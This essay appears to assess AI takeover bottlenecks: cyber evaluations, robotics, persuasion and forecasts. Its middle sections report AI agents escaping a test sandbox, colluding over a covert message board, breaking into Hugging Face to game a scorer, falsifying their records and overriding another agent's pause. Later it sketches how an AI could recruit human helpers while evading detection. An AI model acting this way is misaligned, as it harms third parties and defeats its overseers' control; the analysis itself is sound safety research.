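After that, the tests could no longer measure the leading models well. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, to keep results comparable over time. Without this limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The 4.7-month figure is therefore best read as the pace up to early 2026. There is no reliable public figure from these tasks for the pace since then.

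A real company would usually be a harder target than AISI's simulated networks, which are small and have known weaknesses. The model starts with access to them, nobody is watching for intruders, and much of the usual protective software is missing. The model also isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI said it would build tests with active defenders. Before AISI had published any results from those tests, OpenAI's agents provided evidence from a real network.

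### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

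Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to pass. They found a way to leave one another messages, and then a way to reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

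On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the public internet. The next day other agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its servers. OpenAI counted 41 affected servers. In under 13 hours the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access in several groups of machines. They also copied four private code collections and a limited amount of internal data.

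The investigation found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it and pass the test. They could already work out the answer to any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the answers they had. Before the investigation, Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

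The agents were trying to get a good score on a test, not to take over. That goal did not require them to earn money, set themselves up outside OpenAI or keep control of anything for long. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

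### What the agents could do

The break-in provides evidence about intrusion that AISI's simulations could not, because Hugging Face was a working company with its own security staff. OpenAI describes the environments its agents attacked as hardened, and concludes that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. That is a large change from the cases Google DeepMind had collected a year and a half earlier. But this was only one company, and the agents started with login details that were publicly visible. A bank or a military network might have stopped them sooner.

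The number of agents also matters. AISI tested one attempt at a time, whereas hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together and shared what they found. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1-in-200 chance of finding a way in, and their chances are independent. Without communication, we would expect three or four to succeed. If they communicate, all 700 get in as long as at least one finds a way, which has a 97% chance of happening. A group that communicates can therefore be far more capable than its typical member. In practice the agents' chances were not independent, since they ran mostly on one model and would tend to miss the same things.

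The agents organised themselves to a degree that surprised many readers of the reports.

One agent with a large remaining budget took over the research notes of an earlier one and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and traced work by nine of them back to this one. Agents specialised, shared tools and agreed on signals for claiming or halting a piece of work. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. The investigators think the group reached several results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

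These are planning and coordination skills, which Bengio and colleagues list under agentic capabilities. In METR's 2023 tests, agents lost track of what their own copies were supposed to do. In 2026, agents that were never meant to interact could keep a shared project going for days.

The agents' coordination was far from perfect. Some blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop. Others followed other agents too readily. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated it as permission and continued. A few agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and declined to join. A system planning a takeover would have to deal with such refusals unless all its copies shared its aims.

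The agents were much better at carrying out an operation than at deciding whether it was worth carrying out. Their largest mistake was to spend days on an elaborate attempt to get around a check that did not exist. They could easily have tested whether it existed by having one agent submit its answer. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar weakness in agents that kept polishing a research paper when they should have questioned its approach.

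### What stopped them

The attack had lost most of its force before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process stopped them, since the agents had not expected to run out of budget together.

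The agents depended completely on computers that OpenAI was paying for. They had administrator-level access to another company's machines, yet the attack faded when their runs ended. To keep going, they would have needed to set up working copies of themselves elsewhere, which models still struggled to do in the 2025 replication tests. The agents had no evident reason to try this, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence about whether they could have.

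OpenAI's own network took longer to secure. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to it and gained full administrator access to a research cluster (a group of linked computers). Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model and regained access using material that earlier agents had left behind. One group's progress could therefore outlast its own runs and pass to agents running on another model.

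People had seen warning signs well before then. An agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, and an internal team noticed such activity later that month. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected system, which also wiped the message board, and then restarted its tests. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The company began shutting the tests down only after another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

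Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it regained control fairly quickly. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began to rebuild the compromised cluster. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. The agents had gained access faster than people understood the situation, but they had no means of resisting the response.

Some agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, mostly to fool the automated scorer, but investigators found only small-scale successes. More careful concealment might have given the agents more time, but the delay in July happened largely because people had seen some of the evidence and not recognised what it meant.

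The missing safeguards limit what the episode can show about models in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that, in later tests, using the instructions and software of its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also estimates that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. These findings concern whether models will attack and whether people will notice, and they don't change the evidence about the models' abilities.

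### Anthropic's evaluations and the institute's runs

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached the outside world. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. The earliest cases dated from April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

These cases add to the evidence that AI models can break into real systems as well as simulated ones, and that models from more than one company can do so. They are weaker evidence about the other steps in a takeover. The models were being tested on their hacking skills, and a mistake in the set-up let them reach real organisations. People had therefore accidentally provided access that a system would otherwise have to gain for itself. The break-ins were a by-product of the tests, and there was no sign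 that the models tried to gain lasting control.

The AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 122 runs, or roughly one for every six runs. This count is mainly evidence about propensity. It doesn't measure how far an agent could have gone, and overstepping the limits of a test doesn't mean that an agent is trying to take over.

Together, the incidents make it hard to argue that AI still has to learn to break into computers before a takeover could happen, but which computers it can break into remains debatable.

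### The shortfalls that remained

How far AI falls short against well-defended networks is still unknown. The shortfall may also grow, because defenders have the same models. AISI notes that security staff have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and OpenAI tightened its own network after July. Suppose AI is two doublings short of being able to break into a well-defended network and improves at AISI's pace of one doubling every 4.7 months. It would catch up in about nine months if the defences stayed fixed, but in about 43 months if they doubled in strength every six months. The two-doubling shortfall and the six-month figure are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured either.

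But some routes to takeover don't require breaching the best-defended targets. A system seeking money or computing power could look for weak networks among thousands of organisations. One seeking influence over future AI models would mainly target its developer's research network. In July, agents obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network.

Keeping what it had taken would be harder for such a system. The July agents held their access for days and lost it once people acted. In both companies' networks, the defenders could revoke logins, rebuild machines and switch the agents off. A lasting takeover would require the system to survive these responses for months or years, either by running on computers its opponents did not control or by making them unwilling to turn it off.

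Weak judgement probably mattered less for intrusion than it would for a takeover. An intruder sees at once whether an attempt has worked, so it can try many bad ideas and still succeed. A false belief about an opponent could ruin a plan for taking power, just as a false belief about the scorer wasted the agents' work.

Even an AI system that could break into any computer would control only what computers already control, which includes money, communications and much industrial equipment. AISI's Cooling Tower results suggest that models were beginning to reach industrial equipment, at least in undefended simulations. But an intruder that can shut down a power station cannot necessarily keep one running, because that also takes physical work, such as replacing worn parts, bringing in fuel and repairing lines after a storm. The system would need machines that could do this work, or people it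 could pay, persuade or force to do it.

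## After 2026: physical production and human cooperation

Many forecasters expect physical production to be the last component of a takeover scenario to become possible. Whether it delays the takeover depends on how well people can substitute for robots.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to describe the point at which AI would no longer need people. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The population includes the AI systems and everything that sustains them, such as chips, chip factories, power plants and robots.

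To stay switched on, the AIs would have to direct robots to constantly maintain the power grid and the buildings that housed the chips, and eventually to replace all of it. At first they could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by making their software more efficient. After that they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would run short of some materials and have to invent new technology. Cotra thought it clear that AI systems could not yet do this.

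Cotra's test depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If a model knew how to run a power station but people still did all the work there, the model would lose its electricity soon after they died. She expects the gap between AI being able to do this work and actually doing it to be short, because companies would race to automate the production of AI as soon as they could. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

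Self-sufficiency matters most for scenarios that end in human extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. This gives AIs a reason to wait only if they want to survive and understand what they depend on. A system that did not care about its own survival, or that overestimated what its robots could do, might attack anyway.

AIs might be able to take lasting control before they are self-sufficient, if human workers obey them. Cotra thinks AIs might control the world firmly while people still carried out key physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed.

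### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Automation advances by degrees, which a yes-or-no test of self-sufficiency doesn't capture. In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra marks three points in that progress by asking how much output an industry would lose if all its people vanished. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. In farming, for example, losing the machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but the machines would produce nothing without farmers to run them.

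An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output, because working with them lowers output more than their contributions raise it. Chess is already past this point, since a human working with a computer can't improve on the computer's moves. The figures below are invented.

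| Stage | Output with people and AI | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Just past adequacy | 100 | 5 | 50 |
| Just past parity | 100 | 35 | 30 |
| Just past supremacy | 100 | 105 | 10 |

People and machines need each other, so the two losses don't have to add up to 100. At parity, people may still be much better than AI at important parts of the work. Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point where firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. That point lies between parity and supremacy.

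Adequacy is hard to observe because nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could barely run it. It may also fall short of self-sufficiency. If chips lasted five years on average, the AIs would have to replace about a fifth of them every year to keep the same number running, and an industry that had only just reached adequacy might not manage that.

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, the factories that make them, those factories' suppliers and the power plants. She expects research to pass all three first. She would not be very surprised if it had already reached adequacy, although she thinks teams of AI agents working without people would probably get stuck within weeks. The agents that could not rescue their failing research projects in mid-2026 fit that guess. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity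 a couple of years later and supremacy within another year.

Parity in research would in effect give the AI industry millions of researchers instead of thousands. Cotra expects them to produce systems that can learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and operating robots, from far less data than today's models need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, she writes, every country would depend on a fully automated military and AI systems could take over trivially.

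Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects the same order. He told 80,000 Hours that most people will still be doing their jobs much as they do now when AI companies' internal systems become superintelligent. He thinks such systems would learn to operate robots very quickly, and that making enough robots would be harder. *AI 2027* allows about a year for this. Kokotajlo and his co-authors guessed that superintelligent managers could transform an economy about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War. They based that factor on how much faster the best industrialists already are than their competitors, so it is a long extrapolation from a rough comparison.

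### Two forecasts

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, debate how quickly AI could master the physical world. Both use Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI. She thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

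Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical and mental work in parallel, as they are now trying to do, and that AI becomes much more intelligent in general. Lee relies more on the history of robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they apparently needed no major technical breakthrough. Lee suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. He also expects Waymo to take years to replace most taxis, even though its driverless cars already work.

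A company with vastly better AI, or a government afraid of losing a war, might accept costs that Starship could not, because Starship had to earn money from lunch deliveries. Kokotajlo points to American car factories that switched to making aircraft during the Second World War, and to Ukraine, which now makes several million drones a year. But engineers already knew how to build aircraft and drones, whereas Lee doubts that anyone yet knows how to build a robot that could replace a person.

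### Hands and minds

Today's humanoid robots can walk, dance and pick things up, but they are not very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their software rather than their hardware. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more useful, and faster AI research would soon speed up production too.

Lee thinks robot bodies are also far behind. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift an object without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is even more pessimistic, arguing in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's machines will not become dexterous however much money investors spend on training them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, understood his argument to be that robots lack the sensors to record what people feel when they handle things, so developers have no suitable data to train them on. She also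 gave a common reply, that robots could use other sensors, just as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than human eyes.

Experts disagree just as widely about timing. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the gap "a few-years-away problem", as quoted in Scientific American. Six months later Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

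Tesla's experience suggests that both hands and AI are holding back humanoid robots. In October 2026 the company began making its Optimus robot on a production line, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, delayed customer deliveries until late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he cited problems with hands, durability and AI. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports from the company's earnings call that the designs of most other moving parts are nearly settled, but the hand's custom gears and long-term reliability still need work. Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will generate training data by practising tasks repeatedly. If other companies also need thousands of robots to train good robot AI, progress on that AI will depend partly on manufacturing.

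Factories provide some direct comparisons between humanoid robots and people. In a wheel-bearing workshop, humanoids needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. They now succeed more than 98% of the time but are still slower than a skilled worker, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. In 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), the head of Aitu, a Chinese company that makes robots for garment factories, says its prototype works at 20% to 30% of a person's efficiency. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that another company's robot beat a worker at one narrow job. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure AI's Figure 02 robots did a single operation for 11 months. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* calculates their pace from the published totals and adds that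 carmakers rarely publish a comparable figure for human workers.

| Task | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Loading wheel-bearing parts | 35–40 seconds | About 15 seconds |
| Handling fabric for a sewing machine | 20–30% of a worker's efficiency | 100% |
| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | 12.9 seconds at best | About 18 seconds |
| Loading sheet metal at BMW | About 50 seconds | Not published |

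Most of these figures come from companies that make or use the robots. They also describe work in places people had prepared for it. An Aitu manager told Xinhua that humanoids can perform single processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people. City News Service expects humanoids to be unable to do skilled car-making jobs, such as welding and fitting wiring, for at least another eight years. A power station after a storm would be much less orderly than these workshops.

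### Repair and scale

A human body can work for decades and heal minor injuries by itself. Lee contrasts this with a robot that must go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* reports that Musk said in October that it would make no sense to sell a robot that breaks after a few weeks. BMW's trial logged about 1,250 hours of robot work in 11 months, or roughly 26 hours a week.

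Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but said nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough to start that trend. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations, and it was very hard to tell how long the company would need to reach 99.99%.

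The trend may have begun. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites the research firm IDC's estimate that makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. If the total for 2026 is 50,000 and shipments double every year after that, makers will have built about 100 million by the end of 2036. That is close to the end of Cotra's ten years, and it fits Lee's estimate that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra and Lee differ mainly over whether today's machines are that prototype.

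Short-lived robots would delay this less than one might expect, as long as production kept doubling. With yearly doubling, half of all robots ever made are less than a year old, so if each robot lasted only one year, the number of working robots would reach any given level just one year later than if they lasted forever. If each lasted a month, the delay would be about four years. This calculation understates Lee's objection, because customers would not keep buying robots that broke after a month, and production would then stop doubling.

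Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have risen fast, but IDC estimates that about 70% of the robots shipped in early 2026 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres, while about 30% went into real work, up from 16% in 2025. Gartner, another research firm, expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoids in full production in factories and supply chains by 2028.

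Tesla's plans are much more ambitious. Its production line for Optimus robots is where it used to make two of its car models, which is the kind of conversion Kokotajlo had in mind. Musk says reaching 20,000 robots a week will take at least a year. That rate is about a million a year, well above the 750,000 that IDC expects the whole industry to pass by 2030. Tesla has not disclosed how many it makes now. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said the slowest part of the supply chain will determine how fast production can go.

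The number of robots also says little about how much work they do. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes a measure proposed by the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT:

effective work hours = active robots × autonomous hours × output compared with a benchmark

Compared with a worker who loads wheel-bearing parts in 15 seconds, a robot that needs 37.5 seconds does 40% as much work in the same time. At that rate, 10,000 robots would do the work of 4,000 people working the same hours. Robots could make up some of the difference by also working at night.

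### Unwritten knowledge

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent which faults. Other industries also depend on unwritten knowledge. 潮新闻 describes experienced workers in chemical plants who can tell from a machine's noise or vibration what is happening inside it.

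Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip factories cannot keep up with the demand for AI chips, which would make automating the work profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent system faced with an unfamiliar task could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is not sure that automation would bring such large gains. He expects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and that people remain to handle the exceptions.

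Collier raised the further difficulty that chip production depends on mines, transport and thousands of components from other industries, and many of the tasks involved may not be valuable enough for anyone to train a special system. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. She argues that training on a very broad range of text produced essay writing, conversation and programming at around the same time, without developers having to automate each one separately, and she expects something similar for physical work. Nobody has yet shown this with robots, and the factory evidence from 2026 consists mostly of machines trained for one station at a time.

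Unwritten knowledge is a much greater obstacle to an AI causing human extinction than to an AI taking control. If the Taiwanese engineers are still alive and working, an AI in charge can watch them, ask them questions and learn at its own pace.

Cotra also warns against treating robots as the only way for AI to become self-sufficient. Very advanced AI might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that can reproduce themselves. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably find some solution, but thinks it might take a new kind of technology and decades of work. There is hardly any evidence on this route, and Cotra mainly claims that it is hard to justify giving it a very low probability.

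### How many people an AI would need

Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would start by paying millions of people to build factories and work in them, rather than wait for robots. The workers would not need any skill, because an AI could watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. Lee accepts that AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do.

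Lee and Cotra disagree about how many people this would take. Cotra suggested that a mostly automated economy with millions of robots might need only thousands of people for the remaining jobs. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions. His examples are mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables. A robot may be able to do 99% of such a job, but someone must be on site for the rest, so an AI that needs a mineral from a mine in Chile would need people in Chile.

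The number of people an AI economy needs depends on where the remaining human work is, as well as how much of it there is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the economy involves ten million full-time jobs' worth of physical work. If robots do 99% of it, 100,000 jobs remain for people, and if they do 99.99%, 1,000 remain. But if the work is spread over 50,000 sites and each site must have someone on hand, the AI still needs 50,000 people in the second case. To need fewer, it would have to make the robots at some sites completely independent or do without those sites.

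The wheel-bearing robots show how much the last few per cent of a success rate matter. A robot that takes 40 seconds per part handles 720 parts in an eight-hour shift. At a 98% success rate, it fails about 14 times, and if a person has to fix each failure, the robot needs help roughly every half hour.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She thinks the exact number matters a lot for takeover scenarios. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group that the AI had coerced or won over might be enough to sustain it.

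### Directing unskilled workers

Unskilled people can substitute for robots only if AI can get good work out of them. The best experimental evidence on this comes from a biology laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn techniques that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

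Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the group without AI (6.6%), so the difference means very little. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but chance could also explain that gap. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

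So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The participants' habits may explain part of the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Four in ten people in the AI group never sent the models a picture. The models also often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use.

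Kokotajlo imagines an AI that watches workers continuously and gives them orders, whereas novices in the trial decided when to ask for help and had to judge the answers themselves. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer errors about DNA and understand images better. It is therefore a poor estimate of what AI could achieve with willing novices at the end of 2026. It does show that models that beat experts on written biology tests could still add little to what beginners managed in the lab.

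### Persuasion

An AI that depends on people also has to get them to cooperate, and models have improved more at this than at hands-on work. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI (without being told which) for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

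| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to help the human debaters do well. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics. The researchers paid them for about eight hours of research, and they could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

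The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

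In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

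### From persuasion to labour

Giving away a few pence is a much smaller commitment than doing tiring and sometimes dangerous work for years as a miner or power-station engineer, who would also have plenty of time to reconsider. The experiment's participants had agreed to chat with a stranger for money, and nobody else was trying to change their minds. A worker with doubts about an AI employer could talk to family, colleagues or the police, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already trusts. An AI could keep talking to its workers every day, but the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

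People already work for pay at companies whose owners they have never met and whose plans they don't know. An AI with enough money and a company to act through could hire them for ordinary jobs without persuading them of anything. The difficulty would be keeping the money and the company, which requires banks, courts and officials to go on treating the company as legitimate. Persuading those few people might help the AI more than persuading millions of workers. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related concern that misaligned systems could sway the people responsible for auditing them.

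An AI that recruits helpers in secret must also avoid being reported. Suppose it asks 1,000 people to do something plainly illegal, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 1% chance of reporting it. It can expect about ten helpers, but the chance that nobody reports it is only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An AI that must stay hidden would do better to disguise its requests as normal work or approach very few people.

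After an open takeover, the AI would no longer need secrecy and could use force, but it would still depend on its workers, who could strike, work slowly or damage equipment. Lee hopes people would not put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece. Tens of millions of workers spread over the world would be very hard to watch and replace. Better robots would make human cooperation easier to secure because the AI would need fewer people, and a few hundred workers would have far less power to resist. Cotra wants researchers to map everything that goes into producing AI, count the people it depends on and track how that number changes each year.

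## How long forecasts of the bottleneck have held

Since 2023, researchers have named at least seven abilities as bottlenecks for AI systems. Two of those claims, both about work done on a computer, were largely out of date within about two years. The claims about physical work have held up better, but most of them are recent. Few of the researchers said what the next bottleneck would be.

### Long-term memory

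Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, called long-term memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its mental abilities. They measure progress using ten components from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points.

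| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In 2023, GPT-4 scored zero on four components, so no single one was furthest behind. By 2025, GPT-5 scored above zero on three of the four, and only memory storage was still at zero. Memory storage accounted for 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked.

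Memory storage means taking in new information and keeping it, such as a correction that the model should still follow weeks later. Without it, a model has to relearn its situation in every interaction. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would still be severely limited, so they recommend publishing the whole profile, not only the total.

Developers could already work around the problem by putting everything a model needed to know into a very large context window, or by giving it a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues called these workarounds "capability contortions" and warned that they can make a system look more general than it is. They also expected large context windows to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information.

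In a takeover scenario, such a workaround only has to work well enough for the task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used notes on their message board to keep a shared project going for about five days, and the notes were enough for them to break into a company. Reading someone's notes is a poor replacement for learning from experience, though, and nobody has shown that it would be enough for a plan lasting months.

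Memory may also be a bottleneck for AGI without being one for a takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can carry out complex cyber campaigns and one that can sustain and defend itself indefinitely. A system might be able to do either without remembering things as a person does.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues judged that AI was unlikely to score 100% on their definition of AGI within a year. No published score shows whether they were right. In August 2026 their website for the definition still used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples. A companion article, AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sorts the remaining gaps by whether closing them would take ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the invention of today's language models.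 Gaps that need only engineering should close first, so the sorting is also a rough forecast of the order in which the gaps will close, which will be easier to test later.

### The record of seven claims

The other six claims have come up already, with the evidence for them.

| Bottleneck | Named by | Date | Status in late 2026 | Next bottleneck named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from errors in multi-step tasks | Kinniment and colleagues | 2023 | Overcome for technical faults, but not for failed research plans | No |
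| Network intrusion | Rodriguez and colleagues | March 2025 | Overcome against some real networks; unknown against the best defended | No |
| Research judgement | Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Still holds | Yes: computing power for experiments |
| Last steps of replication | AI Security Institute | 2025 | Unknown, because the scores are over a year old | Partly: avoiding detection |
| Robot dexterity | Brooks | September 2025 | Still holds | Not by Brooks; Lee names mass production |
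| Long-term memory storage | Hendrycks and colleagues | October 2025 | No newer score; written notes do part of the work | No order given |
| Laboratory skill | Hong and colleagues | 2026, using mid-2025 models | Unknown for current models | No |

Seven claims are a small sample, and hindsight influenced the choice. People remember a claim more easily if a striking event later overturned it.

Most of the claims were right about the systems of their time. The weakest is the one about laboratory skill, because the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit from AI. The claim about memory is right for a model working alone, but less accurate for one that can keep notes.

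The claim about error recovery held for roughly two years, until models began to complete a large share of hour-long software tasks. The claim about network intrusion held for 13 months, counting to when a model first took over a whole simulated company network, or 16 months, counting to the Hugging Face break-in.

The claims that still stand may not be more durable than those that failed. At the end of 2026, the claim about research judgement was 20 months old, the one about dexterity 15 and the one about memory 14. The intrusion claim failed at about the same age. The ages of the surviving claims are only the minimum time they will have lasted.

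The evidence about physical work is older. Morris and colleagues cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes little computation compared with basic perception. People have long used this observation to explain why machines master chess before they can clear a table. As a forecast of which abilities machines gain first, it has lasted nearly 40 years, although it has held up better for manual tasks than for hearing and speech, on which GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10.

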